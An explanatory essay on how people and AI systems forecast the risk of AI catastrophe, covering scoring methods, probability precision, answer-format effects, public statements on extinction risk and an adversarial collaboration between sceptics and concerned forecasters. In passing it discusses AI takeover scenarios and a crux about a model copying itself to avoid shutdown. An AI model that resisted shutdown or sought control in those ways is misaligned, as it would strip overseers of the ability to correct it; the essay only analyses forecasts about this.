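*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Tetlock and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward people for forecasts on questions that have no answer yet. It divides skilled forecasters into two groups and scores each forecaster by how close she comes to the other group's median forecast. If she expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to work out the truth herself.

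Their experiment gave 1,284 people ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which would be answered by the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did almost equally well and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which also took into account the range of values each person thought possible, the group scored on actual outcomes did slightly better than the group trying to match the panel.

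Reciprocal scoring therefore made people try harder on questions with checkable answers. Karger and colleagues then used it when asking superforecasters how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this second study only shows how the method would be used, since nobody can observe the right answers, and that researchers have yet to test the method outside the original set-up.

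The method can go wrong in several ways. If everybody expects everybody else to guess zero, they can all guess zero and win. Karger and colleagues suggest preventing this by including some people known to make an effort. Friends in different groups might agree on an answer, so organisers need to keep the groups anonymous. A forecaster who has read an obscure article has a reason to ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't read it. The researchers reply that large groups will find most things. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only about a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

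The worst problem with using reciprocal scoring for AI catastrophe is that both groups may share an error. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result. Someone who privately thought the chance was 30% would have got the best reciprocal score by saying about 2%, even though 30% was the better forecast. Skilled forecasters are usually close to the truth about rain or oil prices, so predicting their answers is nearly the same as predicting what will happen. Nobody has shown that this holds for extinction. A reciprocal score can show how well a forecaster understands what other careful people think, which is worth knowing, but not whether those people are right.

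### AI forecasters

Conditional trees require answers to dozens of linked questions, and superforecasters are slow and expensive. AI systems could answer thousands. In July 2026 they roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasts about future real-world events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

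ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Some are about data such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those by May. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often require judgement about unusual events. Cassi's system has since ranked above the superforecasters on this second kind too.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, though superforecasters do better in teams. The AI systems are answering different questions from the humans, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, and Gneiting and Raftery's warning applies. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

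Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price they were given, after adjusting for the number tested. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so the objection applies to them too. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but no market offers a meaningful price on human extinction.

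On questions with answers within months, the best AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best people. The newest comparison avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus answered the same questions as a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. A year earlier they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

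Much less is known about the questions that matter most for catastrophe, which are conditional questions such as how likely it would be under a given policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that forecasters should give probabilities under different policies because governments want to know how a policy would change the risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters.

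Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Governments may be more likely to restrict AI after a frightening accident, so the chance of catastrophe *given* restrictions could be high even if restrictions make everyone safer. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to find out whether AI systems can separate cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

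AI systems also seem to make the same mistakes as people when forecasting AI. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, at most a few months before OpenAI published its AI's solution to one. An AI system that has matched superforecasters on elections and share prices therefore deserves less trust on the probability of AI catastrophe than on those subjects.

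It is also unknown whether forecasters who are accurate over months are accurate over years. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, though only on when such AI arrives. If he does not, it would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one.

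## How much information does a precise or a rough number carry?

A forecaster who says 17% could have said "about 20%" or just "unlikely". Researchers can test whether the extra detail improves accuracy if they have enough forecasts on questions with known outcomes. The largest such test used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournaments between 2011 and 2015.

### Making precise forecasts vaguer

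Friedman and colleagues took forecasts that people had given as percentages and made them vaguer. They sorted each forecast into the range that a verbal term covers, replaced it with the middle of that range and scored it again. For example, a forecast of 47% became 50%, the middle of "roughly even chance" in Directive 203. If some people had answered in words instead, their forecasts couldn't have been scored properly, because an analyst who says "high confidence" could mean 70% or 90%.

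They tried four sets of ranges. The first was the list in Directive 203, and the second was a National Intelligence Council list that divides the scale into seven equal parts. The third had three parts, for low, moderate and high confidence, so every probability from 67% upwards became 83.3%. The fourth had two parts, for phrases such as "we assess", which imply little more than that a statement is probably true.

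Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers calculated a Brier score for each group on each question. If rounding raised a group's score from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted that as a loss of 25%. The table gives the average loss across 380 questions.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Directive 203 | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
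|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 18% | 49% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original scores were so low. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 3% chance to something that doesn't happen. Her score is 0.0009. With two ranges, her forecast becomes 25% and her score 0.0625, which is 69 times as high. Questions like this raise the average loss. Superforecasters' median loss was 142% with two ranges and only 1.7% with Directive 203.

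The evidence against "we assess" is very strong, but the evidence against the current official list, in Directive 203, is fairly weak. Rounding to that list made ordinary forecasters' scores less than 1% worse, though the loss was consistent. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier version of the study, rounding to the list worsened scores on 72% of the 288 questions.

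The method also underestimates how much accuracy is lost by using words, because it assumes that every reader takes "unlikely" to mean 32.5%, the middle of its official range. The median participant in Kucharski's quiz took it to mean 20%. In practice, an agency that uses words loses accuracy both when the analyst picks a term and when the reader interprets it.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal ranges each person could divide the probability scale into before finer divisions stopped making a detectable difference to accuracy. The average superforecaster could use about 11. For an average forecaster who was not a superforecaster, their figures imply three or four, fewer than the seven on the official lists. These are minimums, because a small loss of accuracy is detectable only in people who have answered many questions. People who had the hour of training or worked in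 groups could use more ranges. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made no clear difference, so being one of Kent's "poets" is not a good reason to avoid numbers.

### Forecasts near zero

Most disputed estimates of AI catastrophe are at the low end of the scale, where superforecasters' results differ from everyone else's. When the researchers rounded superforecasters' forecasts of 0–14% to the middle of that range, about 7%, the scores became 86% worse on average. Rounding their forecasts near 50% made the scores only 1.8% worse. Superforecasters could evidently tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance on the kind of question IARPA asked.

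Ordinary forecasters mostly could not make useful distinctions among very low probabilities. Rounding their lowest forecasts to 7% made their scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly better on the median question. On the logarithmic score, rounding improved both the average and the median. Presumably, many of the people who said 1% or 2% were overconfident. This fits the War College experiment, in which officials were more overconfident when they answered in percentages. It is also a reason to be wary when someone with no forecasting record puts the risk from AI at 0.1%.

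The study can't show whether even superforecasters can tell 0.1% from 1%, because the lowest range in this analysis covers everything up to 14%. The researchers also had to change every 0% forecast to 1% before calculating logarithmic scores, to avoid infinite penalties.

### Questions that closed within months

Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Hubinger's "next decade" is about 48 times as long. Friedman and colleagues checked whether easy, last-minute forecasts explained their results. They set aside 109,240 "lay-ups", meaning forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made within two weeks of the close, and divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon. Precision generally helped in every group, so it isn't only useful when the answer is nearly known, but even the longest of these horizons was short compared with a decade.

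Feedback matters as much as the horizon. The project picked the top 2% of its forecasters after a year of results as superforecasters, and they kept doing well in later years, but nobody can pick forecasters of human extinction this way.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) accept this limit. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and several co-authors had accused the programme of using "sports-like tournaments" to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and his colleagues reply that they wanted to help intelligence analysts make better judgements, which required questions with quick answers, and that assessing extreme risks was never the aim. They add that good tournament forecasters catch most events while raising few false alarms, whereas Taleb wants people to hear about dangers to a whole system even if many of the alarms prove false.

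Both aims are reasonable, but a speaker who follows Taleb should be careful not to inflate her probability. If she believes the chance of catastrophe is 1% but says 10% to get people to prepare, her listeners can't tell what she believes. She could instead say 1% and argue that a 1% risk is far too high to accept.

### Is 1% close to 10%?

Whether a tenfold difference counts as large depends on the scoring rule. On the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to her expected score. On the logarithmic score, she adds

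*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

If she believes 1% and says 10%, the Brier penalty is 0.09² = 0.0081. The logarithmic penalty is 0.01 × ln(0.1) + 0.99 × ln(1.1), which is −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071. The table compares these penalties with those for other ways of changing a number.

| Believed | Stated | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
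| 40% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 17% | 20% | 0.0009 | 0.0029 |

Reporting a 1% probability as 10% is a slightly smaller mistake than reporting 40% as 50% under the Brier score, because that score depends only on the gap in percentage points. The first mistake is three and a half times as large as the second under the logarithmic score, because that score depends on ratios, and 10% is ten times 1% while 50% is only 1.25 times 40%.

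This affects how we should read the tournament study, which mainly used the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of some disaster is 0.01%, and an agency reports it as "remote", a term whose range has a midpoint of 3%. The agency has overstated the risk by a factor of 300, but the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0009. Using Directive 203's vocabulary could therefore have very little effect on scores in the study and still badly misstate the chance of extinction.

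*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a measure of precision that suits small probabilities better because it uses log-odds, where the step from 1% to 10% is about six times as long as the step from 40% to 50%. The analyst converts each forecast to log-odds, rounds it, converts it back and scores it, then repeats this with coarser rounding until the score becomes significantly worse. This shows how precise the forecasts were. But the method requires forecasts with known outcomes, and a great many of them when the probabilities are very small.

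The logarithmic score doesn't fully solve the problem either. It penalizes exaggerating a probability from 0.1% to 1% less than a tenth as much as exaggerating one from 1% to 10%, though both errors are tenfold. The two scores measure how well someone predicts what happens, and a person who exaggerates the probability of a very rare event will still be nearly right almost every time. The difference between 0.1% and 1% matters because of the harm the event would do, which neither score includes.

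### When a rough number is enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government could spend $20 billion on a programme that would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. The catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Spent on ordinary health care instead, the money would save one life for every $10,000, or 2 million lives in all.

If the risk is 10%, the programme lowers it by one percentage point and saves 8 million lives in expectation, so it is a better choice than health care. If the risk is 1%, the programme saves 800,000, and health care is better. A government that mistakes a 10% risk for 1% will choose health care and lose 6 million lives in expectation, while one that makes the opposite mistake will choose the programme and lose 1.2 million.

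Mistaking 10% for 8% or 12% would not change the decision, because the programme is the better choice whenever the risk is above 2.5%. Ord's "1 in 10", which he meant only as an order of magnitude, would be precise enough here, since even the bottom of the range it covers, about 3%, is above the threshold. This is the best argument for coarse estimates. If one person says "about 10%" and another says "about 1%", a listener can tell, without knowing either number exactly, that they want different things done.

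A rough number helps less when it is close to the threshold. "About 3%" would leave this government unsure what to do. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* argues that officials face so many decisions that small differences, such as 55% instead of 60%, will change some of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones. That is a good reason for an intelligence agency to keep every digit that carries information. The reason is weaker for AI, where governments face fewer decisions and the other inputs are just as uncertain. If the programme might cut the risk by 3% or by 30% instead of by a tenth, it makes little sense to argue whether the risk is 10% or 12%.

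All this assumes that the person who says "about 10%" would not have said "about 1%" if somebody had put the question differently.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither experts nor superforecasters. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. These figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts and looked sensible.

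The institute then asked the same people the question in a different form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, which was lower than the earlier AI estimate by a factor of 600,000.

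Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks many people who give a low probability don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His team later removed the lowest of the examples, and several people chose the new lowest number. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have meant only that the risk was very low. In the second case, they were using the number like the phrase "almost no chance", and it doesn't belong in a calculation.

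The experiment changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which had more effect. It also doesn't show that the lower answers were better. A list of tiny probabilities may lower people's answers, but a box that asks for a percentage may raise them, because the percentages we see in daily life are mostly between 5% and 95%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who told an interviewer while she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. When asked whether that meant a chance of zero, she said it was more like 15%.

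Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, and Karger said his colleagues had only begun to test which formats make people more accurate about rare events. They can run these tests because deaths from stings and lightning have known rates. Whichever format works best, they will have to assume it also works for an event that has never happened.

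The institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. The effect is probably smaller for them, because most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But the public's answers shifted so much that even an effect a thousand times weaker would turn an expert's 3% into 0.005%.

According to 80,000 Hours, the AI experts started the tournament at 6% for extinction by AI before 2100 and finished at 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. Neither group's estimate moved by an order of magnitude over months of argument, though both groups answered in the same format throughout. Changing the form of the question seems to have had a larger effect on the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises. Their estimate for the whole argument was about five times the product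 of their estimates for the individual premises.

### Who will say "rapid"?

Rewording a question can also alter the answer by changing what people are estimating. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a panel of AI experts slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. So that it could score their answers, it asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the chance of rapid progress, but the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

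The two figures can be far apart. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't. Her best answer is then (0.1 × 90%) + (0.9 × 20%) = 27%, nearly three times her credence. Another expert with the same credence who misread the question as asking for her own credence would have answered 10%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so the average probably mixes answers to different questions.

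A mistake like this is easier to fix than the effect of the answer format, because the institute could ask for both the expert's own credence and her prediction about the panel. But it is still a reason not to read much into the second digit of a survey result, since a few words in the question can change the first digit.

### How many digits should a speaker give?

One digit is usually enough for an estimate of AI catastrophe. Suppose such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three. Rounding to one digit changes a number by a factor of 1.5 at most, as when 1.5% becomes 1%. If the two errors are independent, even this worst case would raise the typical error only from a factor of three to about 3.2. The second digit adds very little information, and including it leaves the estimate open to Pollack's complaint that such figures sound too precise. In the tournaments, where the second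 digit carried some information, people still chose a multiple of ten for half of their forecasts and another multiple of five for a quarter.

A single digit still says more than "a few percent", which might mean 2% or 8%, and much more than "remote".

The second digit is worth keeping when someone wants to compare two of their own estimates. Christiano's estimates of 4% for one year and 15% for three showed that he expected the risk to grow. Readers would have missed this if he had rounded the first figure to 5%, because a constant 5% a year comes to 14% over three years. The pattern is informative even if he can't tell 4% from 5%.

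Forecasters should also keep the extra digits in their own notes and arithmetic, and round only when they tell somebody else the number. Suppose someone who starts at 10% sees five independent pieces of evidence, each 1.2 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first raises her estimate to 11.8%, and all five together raise it to 22%. If she rounds to one significant digit after each piece, she goes back to 10% every time.

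Below 1%, percentages become hard to read, and people may not notice the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. *The Improbability Scale* proposes reporting the negative logarithm of the probability, so that 10% is 1, 1% is 2 and one in a million is 6. Being struck by lightning within a given year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The graduates' estimate for extinction by AI would have gone from 1.7 to 7.5. The scale makes orders of magnitude easy to compare, but listeners could easily get it backwards because a higher score means a smaller danger. Most of them would probably find "1 in 1,000" clearer.

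Because the format affected the graduates so much, a speaker should try both forms before giving a number in public. Someone about to say 2% can ask herself whether she would also say 1 in 50, and whether she thinks AI killing everyone is likelier than a coin landing heads six times in a row (a 1 in 64 chance). If one form seems right to her and the other absurd, her estimate isn't yet good to within a factor of ten, and it would be more honest to say "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%" than "about 1%".

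## Do numbers reveal disagreement that shared warnings hide?

Two people whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a hundred can sign the same warning if it contains no number. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

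In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explains why the Center's statement was only 22 words long. The organisers wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular dangers or remedies, and Hendrycks thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. According to the preamble of the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers also hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Common knowledge means that each expert knows the others are worried, and knows that they know it too, so nobody has to fear speaking out alone.

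On its sign-up form, the Center for AI Safety asked for a name, title and affiliation, but not a probability of AI catastrophe. In an online discussion at the time, one commenter thought a survey of the signatories' probabilities would have had more impact than a petition. Another pointed out that adding claims to a statement makes it more likely that someone you want will refuse to sign it.

### What the signatories believed

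A few signatories have given their views elsewhere. Fortune (2023) quoted a figure from Amodei six weeks after the statement, and he gave another at an Axios event in 2025. The figure for Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, comes second-hand from a commenter who mentioned neither the exact event it covered nor a deadline.

| Signatory | Date | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
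|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Schneier | June 2023 | No number, but he doesn't think AI poses this risk | Extinction | None |
| Scott Aaronson | By mid-2023 | 2% | "Doom" | Unknown |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 1 in 10, as an order of magnitude | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | The next hundred years |
| Dario Amodei | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" | None |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
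| Geoffrey Hinton | Quoted in 2025 | 10%, as advice to governments | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Quoted in 2025 | More than 50% | AI wipes out humanity | None |

The table can't show what a typical signatory believed, because it covers only five of the hundreds of signatories, and people who publish a view have probably thought about the risk more than most. It also can't properly rank the five, because only Ord's figure and Hinton's 10% come with both an event and a deadline, and their events differ.

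Still, the sentence did hide at least one disagreement. Two days after it appeared, Schneier, a security expert who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted he should have paid more attention to that word. If the form had asked for his probability of extinction, he would probably have noticed the word before signing.

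Schneier also quoted three critics of the statement, including Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still a long way off. The critics may have been right, but they couldn't have learned this from the signatures, since nobody had to give a date. For the same reason, the signatures didn't support readers' assumption that the signatories expected disaster soon.

Apart from Schneier, everyone in the table could sign in good faith. The sentence is about priorities, and the risk of extinction can deserve priority at 2% as well as at 50%. But the signatures don't show how much each person would give up to reduce the risk. Someone who puts it at 2% might pay for more safety research but oppose a long pause in AI development, while someone who puts it at 50% might consider a pause urgent.

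### Calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety brought together an even stranger coalition to sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Six days later, *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

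Nate Soares signed it as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects disaster by default. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all think it is dangerous when a company comes to believe its power will benefit everyone.

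The wording allows people to sign for different reasons. An accelerationist can sign because she fears that one company will gain too much power, and a safety researcher because he fears that nobody will be able to control the AI. Asking each signatory for the probability of each danger would reveal this difference. But they can all think it wrong for a company to present itself as safe while racing to build what it warns against, whether the chance of losing control is 1% or 90%.

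At least sixteen people signed both statements, including Hendrycks and the physicist Max Tegmark. Amodei signed the first and runs the company that the second condemns. In 2023 he and those sixteen agreed that the risk of extinction deserved priority, but the statement didn't address whether someone who believes this should build the technology anyway. A table of probabilities wouldn't have exposed that disagreement either, because Amodei's 25% is higher than the estimates of many people who want his company to stop.

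### What does Amodei's 25% mean?

Numbers can also cause misunderstandings. On 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then answered, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly".

Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) to readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central wrote of "AI dooming us all", though the page's web address mentions job losses instead. Shendruk later listed the figure under human extinction.

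Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Together with his 25%, that adds up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is only fairly good or fairly bad. Either he was speaking loosely, or the 25% includes everything short of a great success. A listener can infer little beyond the fact that his probability of extinction is at most 25%.

Comparing estimates of different outcomes can suggest a disagreement that may not exist. Axios reports that Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, so Amodei, who puts the chance of a really bad outcome at 25%, looks more worried. But if Amodei thinks a third of those outcomes would involve extinction, his probability of extinction is about 8%, which is lower than Hinton's. Matching numbers can also hide a disagreement. Amodei's 2023 estimate of "maybe 10% or 20%" looks identical to Hinton's, but it was for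 AI going wrong, which could happen in many ways that leave everyone alive.

### Takeover, extinction and a wasted future

One person can also give several different probabilities of "doom", depending on what the word means. It could mean a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity but some or all people might survive, or extinction, in which everyone dies. Some people care most about a third outcome, in which humanity loses most of the potential value of its long-term future. This could happen without a takeover, for example if a dictator used obedient AI to stay in power forever.

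Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives takeover a 20% chance. She thinks AI would kill everyone in 40% of those cases, so her probability of extinction by this route is 8%. That leaves a 12% chance of a takeover that people survive, and she expects nine in ten of those futures to lose most of their value, which is about 11%. If AI doesn't take over, she thinks there is a 5% chance that people use it to ruin the future themselves, which adds 4%. Her probability of losing most of the future's value is therefore

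8% + 11% + 4% = 23%.

If an interviewer asks for her p(doom), she could honestly answer 8%, 20% or 23%. The 23% depends on her values as well as her forecasts, because she has to decide which futures are worth having. Her estimate for Carlsmith's last premise, that humanity losing power would be an existential catastrophe, also depends on her values.

### Eight weeks of argument

These confusions disappear if everyone estimates the probability that the same event will happen by the same date. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament.

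Eleven participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested many of the second group. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far experts disagree in general.

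Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics and the concerned participants debated for eight weeks, online and in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of the sceptics also questioned specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind.

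| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The groups' medians moved about five percentage points closer together, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

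Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI just after GPT-4 came out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The sixth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, so may have been as worried as before. Under the study's definition, a takeover isn't an existential catastrophe if it leaves millions of people alive for the long term with a large enough economy.

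The medians also make each group look more united than it was. By the end, the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) nearly agreed. The sceptics' estimates differed from one another by a factor of up to 20,000, while the two medians differed by a factor of about 170. As with the college graduates' 1 in 30 million, some of the smallest figures may have meant little more than "almost no chance".

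In a survey at the end, each group could state most of the other's best arguments, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for disaster was too theoretical. The concerned group thought that nobody knew how to align advanced AI and that competition was making developers careless.

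The concerned group's first argument was that *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that this was missing from the sceptics' list of the other side's best points. The omission matters because, as with Carlsmith's premises, people's estimates may depend on whether they think of extinction or survival as the outcome that needs many steps.

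### Which questions explained the gap?

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. A crux is a question, usually with an answer by 2030, that would change people's estimates of the catastrophe's probability. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

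Simple arithmetic explains why a large reduction is hard to find. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think METR has a 20% chance of finding the dangerous ability. These figures are again invented. The table shows how each person would update.

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds it (20%) | 45% | 3% | 42 points |
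| METR doesn't find it (80%) | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points |
| Weighted average | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

Both people would learn something, but the average gap between their estimates would still be 24 points. Under Bayes' rule, each person expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so a question can narrow the average gap only if the two people disagree about how likely each answer is. The institute makes a similar point less formally, arguing that if one question could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

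The two groups' best cruxes also differed. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not very informative for either group. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though people may also just follow their friends.

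Longer-term questions explained much more.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work | 90% | 88% |
| Before 2100, AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI causes an existential catastrophe (final estimates) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Within 1,000 years, AI causes extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |
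| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics expected powerful AI this century (first row) and thought it could eventually do terrible harm (fourth row), but they expected it to take centuries longer to displace people. Someone who heard only "0.12%" and "20%" could wrongly conclude that the sceptics doubted AI would ever be powerful or thought it would be harmless.

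Part of the disagreement is about whether anyone would survive. The sceptics thought AI was about eight times as likely to kill most of humanity as to cause an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group thought it was 1.6 times as likely. But the groups' estimates also differed by a factor of 32 on mass deaths. Their estimates were close only when the question covered 1,000 years and added harms such as very low well-being. The organisers changed the deadline and the harms at once, so it isn't certain which mattered more, though the 405-year difference in the last row suggests that timing mattered a great deal.

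The two groups reached these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless it reasons this way about other subjects too. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since there are no past cases to cite.

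### Locating a disagreement and resolving it

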